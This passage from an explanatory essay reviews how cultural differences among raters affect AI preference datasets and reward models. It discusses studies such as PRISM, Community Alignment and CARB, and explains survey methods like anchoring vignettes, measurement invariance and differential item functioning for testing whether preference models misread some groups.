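Much therefore depends on who does the rating. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three public collections of ratings. The first is an early one from Anthropic, and the third, Community Alignment, is their own:

| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM (2024) | Community Alignment (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
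| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Anthropic's raters each made almost 1,500 comparisons on average, all in English. The published data don't show which rater made each comparison, so nobody can use them to check whether different kinds of people wanted different replies.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to reach a wider range of raters in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited people born in 75 countries and asked them about their backgrounds and values. The participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 chatbots, many of them about controversial subjects such as abortion. Up to four chatbots answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". But all the participants spoke English and worked for an online survey platform, and the sample leaned towards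 white, Western and educated people.

The chatbots' popularity varied by region. One of Meta's Llama models ranked seven places lower in Asia than it did overall, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this variation may be due to chance, because random samples of 100 participants often differed on which of the top ten chatbots was best. People within countries also disagreed widely. If Americans had seen their country's favourite chatbot alongside three randomly chosen others, they would have chosen it only 45% of the time.

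For Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people rated the replies to each of 2,582 questions, so researchers can see how much raters disagree about the same replies.

The researchers also surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants read everyday questions in their own language and chose among four replies, three of which expressed different values, for example religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance of the two. The researchers scored each participant from 0 for always choosing the traditional reply to 1 for always choosing the secular one, and scored a second dimension, from security to self-expression, in the same way. In every country the scores centred on the balanced replies but varied widely. When 21 chatbots answered the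 same questions in English, nearly all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of the participants.

The variation among people is partly due to chance, because each person's score on a dimension came from only about seven choices. Someone who picked at random seven times would score below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a quarter of the time. The chatbots answered every question, so chance affects their scores less and we would expect those scores to be closer together. But chance doesn't explain why they fell on the same side.

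This matters for training because raters can only choose among the replies they see. A grieving user might be comforted by a reply about her faith, but if all four replies are secular, her choice can't reveal that preference. The guest who took tea because her host had no juice had the same problem. When the researchers had chatbots write four replies independently, on average only 15% of sets contained at least one traditional reply. When they asked a chatbot to write four replies "that represent diverse values", the figure was 60%.

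They then had an AI judge pick replies according to a fixed value, such as tradition, and trained chatbots on its choices. Training on the usual replies, even those from PRISM's 21 chatbots, hardly changed what the chatbots wrote. After training on the more varied replies, the chatbots beat their original versions on that value in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge picked the replies and graded the results, but it did both in each condition, so the difference must come from the replies.

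### Three ways to fail a group

Suppose raters in one country mostly choose the blunt reply about the letter, and raters in another mostly choose the gentle one. The second group may have different values, caring more about kindness and less about frankness. If so, a preference model trained on the first group would be wrong about what the second cares about.

But both groups may value frankness equally. Someone in the second group may understand "you might consider changing the opening" as clear criticism and see no reason for the chatbot to be rude. A model trained on the first group's ratings would then get her values wrong, because it would score the gentle reply as less honest when to her it is just as honest.

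Third, the groups may use rating scales differently. Ana gives the blunt reply 90 and the gentle one 80, while Bo gives them 60 and 40. If researchers average the ratings, Bo seems to dislike both replies, though he may just rarely give high marks. Comparisons largely avoid this problem, because Ana and Bo both put the blunt reply first. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are hard to compare between people, so they ranked the chatbots by which one each participant had rated higher. But they counted scores within five points of each other as ties, which gave little influence to a participant who rated everything between 80 and 84.

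Comparing average ratings doesn't show which of the three explanations is correct. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), people in Britain and the United States rated chatbots for emotional support more highly than people in five mainland European countries did. The Dutch gave the lowest ratings, perhaps because they see less benefit in such chatbots or because they seldom choose the highest rating. PRISM's regional rankings largely rule out the third explanation but not the first two. The Community Alignment survey is better evidence for a difference in values because the researchers wrote the replies to express particular values. However, a participant may still have picked the secular condolence because it was shorter.

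### Testing preference models on culture

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) gave seven preference models questions from American opinion surveys and had them score each possible answer. It converted the scores into percentages, as if each model were a population, and compared these with the answers of 60 social groups. Some models matched people much better than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Adding text to steer the models towards a particular group didn't improve the match.

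This is evidence about opinions, so it bears on the first kind of failure. But converting the scores into percentages may account for part of the pattern. A model that gives all the answers similar scores will look like an evenly split population, and will seem to match whichever groups are most divided.

*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a test of 8,576 questions about ten cultures, each in a language of that culture. The questions cover everyday knowledge, values, safety, and idioms. A preference model has to pick the one suitable reply out of four, so guessing would score 25%. The best model, Qwen3-235B, averaged 76.5%, and GPT-4.1 averaged 75.9%. Both are general chatbots that the researchers asked to act as judges. The best model built only to give scores averaged 73.0%. Models did best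 on safety and worst on values.

Qwen3-235B scored higher in Thai (79.8%) than in English (71.5%) or Arabic (69.9%). The questions differ between cultures, so these figures can't show that it understands Thai culture better than English-speaking ones.

The researchers also altered replies to see what affected the models' scores. In some they changed the cultural content, and in others they only reworded the reply, translated it or removed the name of the culture. The best models' scores changed most when the content changed, while weaker models' scores depended more on the wording. Many models also scored the same reply differently in different languages. Some inconsistency is reasonable, because someone who asks a question in Thai usually wants the answer in Thai. But two of the models tended to score English replies higher, which is harder to defend.

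These differences affect chatbots. When the researchers trained the same chatbot separately with 17 preference models, the models with higher CARB scores produced chatbots that did better on three other cultural tests. Scores on an older test, made by translating English questions, hardly predicted these results.

CARB can show that a preference model lacks cultural knowledge, but it is less useful for learning what people in a culture want. Chatbots wrote the suitable replies from reference material about the right culture and the unsuitable ones from material about the wrong culture. Three annotators checked 200 sets of replies for each culture and mostly agreed with the intended answers. But a reply that fits a description of Japan counts as correct even if many Japanese users would prefer another.

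### Steering a preference model by country

If one model can't suit everyone, engineers could train a separate one for each country. Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, tried this with PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. They started from two existing "global" preference models and trained each further on one country's comparisons. In some versions they kept only the comparisons on which the country's raters disagreed with the global model. In others they kept everything but gave strong disagreements less weight:

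weight = exp(global score of the chosen reply − global score of the rejected reply), up to a maximum of 1

If the global model scores the chosen reply 0.1 points below the rejected one, the comparison has a weight of 0.90, but if it scores it 2 points below, the weight is only 0.14. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the choices of other raters from the same country, averaged over the seven countries:

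| Further training | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Only disagreements with the global model | 46.9% | 39.1% |
| All comparisons, strong disagreements weighted less | 61.1% | 63.0% |

Training only on cases where the country's raters disagreed with the global model did worse than chance, because it taught the models to contradict the global model even where the raters agreed with it. Combining this filter with the weights worked best for the smaller model, which reached 63.4% after some tuning. For the larger model, no method did much better than leaving the model without further training.

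The larger model's tiny gains may mean that people in these countries mostly want what everyone else wants, or that there was too little data to learn the difference. The researchers used countries with more than 20 participants and set aside about 15% of each country's participants for testing. For a country with 25 participants, that leaves about four people in the test set.

Even the smaller model's gains may owe little to differences between countries. PRISM contains short replies about controversial subjects, and training on it may have taught the model to judge such replies better, regardless of who rates them. To check this, the researchers could have trained a model for Chile on the same number of comparisons from other countries, but their main comparisons between models don't include one like this.

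Oh and colleagues call comparisons on which a country's raters and the global model disagree "true country-specific preferences". But a Chilean may disagree with the model because she is Chilean, has unusual tastes, or chose an answer by mistake. The researchers acknowledge this and say the label shouldn't be interpreted as "capturing authentic cultural values", which would take ethnographic research to establish. They also warn that their data are in English, so the results may not hold for Chileans and Mexicans who use Spanish or Israelis who use Hebrew. The weights are based on the assumption that a strong disagreement is more likely to be noise or an extreme opinion, but a custom unfamiliar to the global model's raters could also cause strong disagreement.

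### Lists, length and flattery

Preference models can also mispredict what the people who trained them prefer. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote replies to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as they could. Preference models scored the list-like version higher 89.5% of the time and the longer version higher 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their scores conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. They conflicted more than half the time for jargon and vagueness, and least often for lists, which the human raters also liked.

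The researchers trace some of this to the training data, in which raters picked the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one. Those replies may also have been better in other ways. But a model that learns even a small bonus for lists will prefer the list almost every time when nothing else differs, much as the chatbot in the letter example was blunt with everyone. Further training on examples in which the jargon-filled or vague reply loses reduced the conflicts to 32.5%.

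The human raters for four of the five features all lived in the United States or Britain, and all the questions were in English. So the results show that preference models overweight some kinds of style by American and British standards, but they can't show whether the same style means the same thing elsewhere. A numbered list might seem clear to one reader and curt to another, and praise before criticism might seem like flattery or ordinary manners. Vagueness is a flaw in an answer to a scientific question, but Mandarin speakers used it to leave room for another invitation, and Japanese speakers used it to refuse politely.

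Style may also matter less than these experiments suggest. In PRISM, features such as length, lists and refusals together explained only 6% of the variation in ratings, although the researchers limited replies to about 50 words. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how satisfied people are with chatbots, leaves cross-cultural differences in preferred style to future work.

### Reading users' reactions

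Engineers could learn from users' reactions in ordinary conversations instead of hiring raters. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that this feedback was noisy and improved a chatbot's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

The signs of dissatisfaction may also vary by language. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from users' next messages, using ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. In English, comparing each message with the user's previous one raised one method's score from 20 to 33, where guessing would score about 18. A similar method gained five points in Spanish and one in Polish, and lost one in Japanese.

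A user writing in Polish repeated his request almost word for word after a reply that dissatisfied him. A Japanese user also returned to her request, to clarify that she meant the programme currently on television, but she hadn't marked the chatbot's reply as dissatisfying. A system trained to treat repeated requests as complaints would have been right about the first user but wrong about the second.

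This may be an example of the same act meaning different things, but two users can't establish a difference between cultures. The researchers had only 20 conversations in Polish, 26 in Japanese and six in Spanish, and they call the comparison preliminary. They also had too little data in these languages to train the method as they had in English, and that alone could explain the difference.

### Reasons to doubt widespread misreading

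People agree about much of what makes a good reply. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. They disagreed far more about how important it was for a chatbot to reflect their own values, which they rated 54 on average. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), speakers of 14 languages chose between morals for stories, some written by people and some by chatbots. They generally preferred the chatbots' morals, whether or not the human moral came from their own culture. A preference model trained on a narrow group could therefore still correctly predict what people elsewhere prefer on most everyday questions.

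Another reason for caution is that people within a country disagree, so a model's answer can differ from those of many Indians without being wrong about India. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked people in five countries about situations in which a local custom conflicts with what someone wants, such as a guest who is uncomfortable taking off his shoes. Participants agreed least about situations in their own culture. This may be because people know only the general rule for a foreign country, but also know when it is fine to ignore the rule at home. Chatbots could match the majority's choice but poorly predicted how divided people were, with a correlation of at most 0.24.

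A chatbot may also adapt when a user writes in her own language. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, asked chatbots to estimate how people would answer questions from the World Values Survey. Asking in a country's language instead of English brought the estimates closer to that country's real answers in more than 82% of 240 cases. The gains were modest. For China, the average match rose from 0.81 to 0.84 on a 0-to-1 scale, about as much as when they asked in English and told the chatbot to answer as a Chinese person. An earlier study of one chatbot found no benefit from translating questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

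Switching to Persian also improved chatbots' handling of taarof, but it doesn't correct the preference model, which may still give a low score to the reply a user would like best.

There is good evidence that some early groups of raters were small and worked only in English, that people want different replies both within and across countries, and that preference models can reward styles their own raters don't like. It is plausible but not yet shown that the models also misread people who share the raters' values but express them through different choices. To show this, researchers would have to measure people's values separately from the replies they pick. PRISM comes closest, because it asked participants what mattered to them before they rated anything. But those answers were only weakly related to the reasons participants later gave for their choices, even before anyone compared countries.

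## How misreading could be measured

To find out how often a preference model misreads people, researchers need evidence of what those people wanted that doesn't come from their choices. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to a survey method, points out that every measurement needs a standard. Researchers can compare what people say about voting with public records, and what they say about their health with medical tests. Nobody keeps records of what people want, so researchers have to use weaker evidence.

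### Evidence of what someone wanted

Suppose a guest declines tea, and a researcher wants to know whether she would have liked some. He could find out in several ways, but custom can distort all of them:

| Evidence | What it can show | How custom can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Private choice, such as a pot of tea in her room | Whether she takes tea when nobody is watching | She may decline out of habit, or doubt that it is really private |
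| Repeated offer | Whether she keeps refusing | Courtesy may require her to refuse again, or to give in |
| Paid choice | How much money she would give up for tea | Offering a host money may be an insult, and a poorer guest can spare less |
| Follow-up question | What she says she wanted | She may give a polite answer |
| Later regret | Whether she wishes she had accepted | She may hide her regret, or regret only a breach of manners |

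The researcher should therefore combine two kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. If the guest says in private that she wanted tea and also drinks the tea in her room, politeness is unlikely to explain both. The researchers who asked students to rate pens before choosing one also added a second measure, as did those who went back for the lost wallets.

Some people may choose without wanting anything in particular. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. They suggest several signs of a genuine preference, such as giving the same answer weeks later, giving it when the question is worded differently, and acting on it. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from an existing set of ratings, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

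### Rating scales and reference groups

A follow-up question is the cheapest of these methods, but people in different countries use rating scales differently. In *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, 5,162 high school students answered 57 questions on seven-point scales. Students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and the American students chose the extremes most often. Psychologists call habits like favoring the midpoint or the extremes response styles.

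AI models have response styles too. *Jury Duty* (2026) compared models' ratings of material with American and Chinese images to the ratings of people from both countries. The models' ratings differed from the Chinese raters' by an average of 1.03 points and from the Americans' by 1.37. But the models rarely gave a 1 or a 2, and where the two groups disagreed, the models' ratings were closer to those of the more permissive group. A model that rates generously will look closer to whichever group does the same, whether or not it understands that group.

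People also judge themselves against those around them. *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) calls this the reference-group effect and illustrates it with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches feels tall where the average is 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 feels short where the average is 6 feet. If both rate how tall they are, the shorter man will give the higher rating.

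Heine and colleagues suspected this was why questionnaires so often failed to show that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans. In their review, only 42 of 76 comparisons went in the expected direction, when chance would give 38. Yet 14 academic specialists on Japan thought all 23 statements in a common questionnaire distinguished the two cultures in that direction.

The researchers then gave the questionnaire to 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. When the participants compared themselves with people from the other culture, the expected differences were clear. When they compared themselves with people from their own culture, the Canadians scored as more interdependent than the Japanese.

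These answers might only reflect stereotypes, like those the students in Chicago and Shanghai held about bold Americans. Heine and colleagues therefore looked at earlier data in which nobody had mentioned a comparison group. In Canada, students of Asian descent differed as expected from those of European descent, and in Japan, students who had lived in the West differed as expected from those who hadn't. But between the two countries, Canadians scored higher on both independence and attachment to others. The reference-group effect could explain this, but so could a greater tendency among Canadians to agree with any statement on a questionnaire.

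Kusano and Jami (2025) dispute the effect in *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?* They found that people in richer countries rate their own social status higher. This rules out the most extreme version of the effect, in which everyone compares themselves only with their compatriots. But Heine and colleagues had described such comparisons as only one influence on people's answers, and a weaker effect could shrink a difference between countries without removing it. People may also know more about how rich other countries are than about how frank or polite their residents are.

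### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can partly correct for differences in how people use rating scales by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary people as well as themselves. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) call the descriptions of these imaginary people "anchoring vignettes" in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*.

Suppose researchers ask Ana and Bo how much they want to hear about their mistakes, from 0 to 100. Ana answers 70 and Bo 50. Both then rate Carla, who wants to hear only about serious mistakes, and Dev, who wants to hear about every mistake. If y is someone's rating of herself, and z₁ and z₂ are her ratings of Carla and Dev, her position between them is:

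position = (y − z₁) / (z₂ − z₁)

| | Herself or himself | Carla | Dev | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 50 | 90 | 0.5 |
| Bo | 50 | 30 | 55 | 0.8 |

Bo rated himself lower than Ana rated herself, but he wants to hear about more of his mistakes than she does of hers. This formula assumes that each person stretches the scale evenly. King and colleagues also offer a cruder method that avoids this assumption by using only the order of the ratings. With two vignettes, it gives a person a score from 1 (below Carla) to 5 (above Dev). Ana and Bo would both score 3, which means they fall between Carla and Dev.

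King and colleagues tried the cruder method with 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico, asking how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that mattered to them. The Chinese participants claimed more say, although Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party. The participants also rated how much say five imaginary people had in getting the government to address their lack of clean drinking water. Forty percent of the Chinese participants rated themselves below the imaginary person with the least say, who can't vote and "suffers in silence". When King and colleagues used these ratings to correct for differences in how people used the scale, the Mexican participants had more say than the Chinese.

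The method assumes that a person uses the scale in the same way for herself and for the people in the vignettes. Someone who is modest about herself but generous to others violates this assumption. The method also assumes that everyone understands the vignettes in the same way. Vignettes for studying misreading should therefore describe what a person wants, not what she does. If a vignette said only that a guest refused tea twice, some readers would think she wanted tea and others that she didn't.

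### Levels of measurement invariance

Vignettes can correct a single question. When several questions measure the same value, researchers can also check for measurement invariance, the condition that a measure relates to the thing measured in the same way in every group. They usually describe each answer with a formula:

answer = intercept + loading × value + random error

The loading shows how much the answer changes when the value rises by one unit, and the intercept is the part of the answer that doesn't depend on the value. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* describes three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

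| Level | What must be the same in each group | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure the value | Only the general structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Group averages |

Courtesy can break scalar invariance without breaking metric invariance. In the earlier tea example, both groups have a loading of 1, but the first group's intercept is 0 and the second's is −4 because of its norm against accepting. Within each group, guests who want tea more are more likely to accept it, but acceptance rates are a misleading way to compare how much the two groups want tea.

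Researchers often find this pattern in questionnaires. In *Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education*, for example, scales given to Turkish- and English-speaking samples passed the first two levels but failed the third.

The metric level can fail if people understand a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. Asking each rater again doesn't reveal the problem, because both can be consistent in their answers.

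*The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) argues that such strict standards for cross-cultural research come from concerns about fairness in selecting individuals, and seldom suit comparisons of whole societies. It suggests checking instead whether a measure relates to other things as theory predicts. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Christian Welzel, who created a well-known index of values, rejects the strict standards, while Sokolov found that most of the index fails them. The objection is reasonable for rankings of countries, but less so for preference models, because a chatbot's mistake affects the individual it is talking to.

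### Differential item functioning

Researchers can also examine one question at a time. A question shows differential item functioning if people with the same underlying preference answer it differently depending on their group. To test for this, they can use a formula given in *A Comparative Study of the Bias Correction Methods for Differential Item Functioning*:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₁ + β₂θ + β₃G + β₄θG

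In the tea example, p is the probability that a guest accepts, θ is how much she wants tea, and G is 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. If β₃ isn't zero, guests from the two groups accept tea at different rates even when they want it equally. If β₄ isn't zero, the size of this difference depends on how much they want tea. Researchers first fit the formula without the last two terms, then add them one at a time and check whether each addition improves the predictions by more than would be expected by chance.

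In the tea example, β₂ is 1, β₃ is −4 and the other two coefficients are zero. So among people who want the tea equally, the odds of accepting are about 55 times as high in the first group (e⁴ ≈ 55).

Nobody can observe θ, so researchers usually use a person's total score on all the questions. As *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains, this assumes that questions favouring one group cancel out those favouring the other. If every question asks about accepting something, courtesy will lower the second group's total as well. The test would then match polite guests who want tea with blunt guests who don't, and could miss the misreading.

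The method works better when courtesy affects only some of the questions. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) tested a two-language questionnaire about AI agents for online dating. Questions about sending one's own agent to contact people worked the same way in both languages, but two questions about being contacted by an agent did not. One explanation it offers is that people decide for themselves whether an agent saves time, but rely on shared norms to decide whether it is polite to accept contact from one.

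Even a clear result doesn't prove that a question is unfair. *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments* gives the example of asking men and women about carrying heavy objects. Men and women with the same overall level of physical functioning may answer differently because they differ in strength.

### A test for preference models

Researchers could combine these tools to test whether a preference model misreads one group more than another. The design that follows is a proposal, not a published experiment.

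The researchers recruit people from two groups that are thought to differ in how they give criticism. Each participant brings a letter she intends to send. Before seeing any replies, she says in private whether she mainly wants to hear about every mistake or to get encouragement. She then sees two chatbot replies and keeps one. Both mention the same mistakes, but one lists them bluntly and the other surrounds them with praise.

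People from both groups then read the letter, the replies and her choice, and say which of the two things she wanted. A preference model can't answer that question but can score replies, so the researchers give it the same conversation with two possible next messages, one pointing out more mistakes and one encouraging her to send the letter. They count the higher-scoring message as the model's answer.

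The two messages should be equally long, since preference models often score longer messages higher. The test also needs both people who want their mistakes pointed out and people who don't, because if everyone wanted it, a model that always chose the message pointing out mistakes would get a perfect score. To check the private answers, the researchers can ask the question again a week later in different words and let each person privately choose one of the two messages for themselves.

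The results might look like this:

| Who infers the want | Wrong about the first group | Wrong about the second group |
|---|---|---|
| People from the first group | 20% | 35% |
| People from the second group | 35% | 20% |
| Preference model | 20% | 30% |

Here the model has more trouble with the second group, although that group's members understand each other well. If those members had also been wrong 30% of the time, the explanation might be that the group's choices reveal less about what its members want. As with marshmallows and gifts, the researchers need all the combinations to tell these explanations apart.

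Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, compared models with insiders and outsiders, though on opinions rather than wants. At least 50 Americans from each gender group said whether they found each of 120 online comments toxic. Other people and several models then estimated what share of the group would say so. The models' estimates were more accurate than those of individual people, including members of the group. One model estimated women's views about as accurately as asking three to five women directly. But people did better than most models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ on particular comments. A model can have a low average error and still do poorly where groups disagree, so the test should include many choices on which customs differ.

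The direction of the mistakes matters too. Suppose half of each group wants to hear about every mistake and half wants encouragement. The model could then produce any of these results:

| | Right about those who want every mistake | Right about those who want encouragement | Total error | Share it thinks want encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Second group, case A | 50% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
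| Second group, case B | 65% | 95% | 20% | 65% |

In case B, the model's error rate is the same for both groups, but its inference that most people in the second group want encouragement is still wrong. Researchers can detect this error with the formula for differential item functioning, using the private answer as θ and the model's inference as the response. Using the private answer avoids relying on a total score that courtesy may have distorted.

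### How many choices the test needs

To detect a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, researchers can estimate the number of judgments they need for each group with a standard formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For error rates of 20% and 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

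The 290 judgments in each group have to be independent, which usually means each must be about a different person. If each person supplied ten choices, the model might repeat the same mistake about that person. If mistakes about the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the researchers would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgments, or about 550 per group from 55 people.

It is harder to show that the model's gap is larger than human insiders' gap, because researchers must estimate four error rates instead of two. If insiders misread 20% of the choices from each group, and different people supply the choices for each rate, the researchers would need about 540 judgments per rate. They would probably need fewer if the model and the insiders judged the same choices, since a confusing choice will often mislead both.

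### Countries, stereotypes and private wants

Researchers would probably recruit the two groups by country, but country is a poor proxy for culture. Oh and colleagues, who trained preference models by country, warn that national averages can hide the views of a country's minorities. Suppose the model is wrong about 40% of people who follow a custom of gentle criticism and 20% of everyone else. If 20% of people in one country and 70% in another follow the custom, the model's error rates will be 24% and 34%. Comparing the countries would show a gap of 10 percentage points, half the gap between people who follow the custom and people who don't.

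The researchers should ask each participant how people around them give criticism, and recruit people with different customs within each country. If the model's mistakes depend more on the custom than on the country, the researchers can stop using nationality as a stand-in for custom.

Engineers might also use the results to stereotype people. For example, they might adjust a chatbot to assume that anyone from the second country who picks a gentle reply wants to hear about every mistake. It would then misread the people there who wanted encouragement. The chatbot could instead ask a question, just as a host who isn't sure whether a refusal is sincere can offer again. Researchers could test whether asking helps by giving the model each person's answer to one short question and measuring how much its error falls.

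What people privately want can also differ from what they value. A guest may want tea and still think it right to refuse the first cup, so she might not appreciate a host who poured it anyway. Someone else may want encouragement today but value honesty more when she thinks about it. The test would show whether the model misreads what people want, which is only part of their values. The researchers could learn more by also asking each person how she would have liked others to respond to her choice.

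### What would count against systematic misreading

The strongest evidence against systematic misreading would be that the model is wrong about equally often in both groups and its mistakes don't lean in a particular direction for either. The study would also have to be large enough to detect a problem. With 290 people in each group and an error rate of 20% in both, the researchers could rule out a gap in error rates of more than about 6.5 percentage points, but not a smaller one.

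Some evidence suggests that large gaps between groups aren't universal. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) checked whether a language model's error in predicting individual raters' judgments depended on their demographic group. It found no difference in two datasets. In a third, the model mispredicted 38% of Black raters' judgments and 23% to 30% of judgments by raters from other ethnic groups. But these figures compare the model's answers only with what raters chose, so they can't show misreading.

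If the proposed test found a gap, the researchers would still have to show that customs caused it. They could include choices where both groups have the same custom, such as which of two train times to take. A gap that appeared only where customs differ would be good evidence of misreading. If the gap were just as large for the train times, the model might instead be worse at understanding the second group's language.
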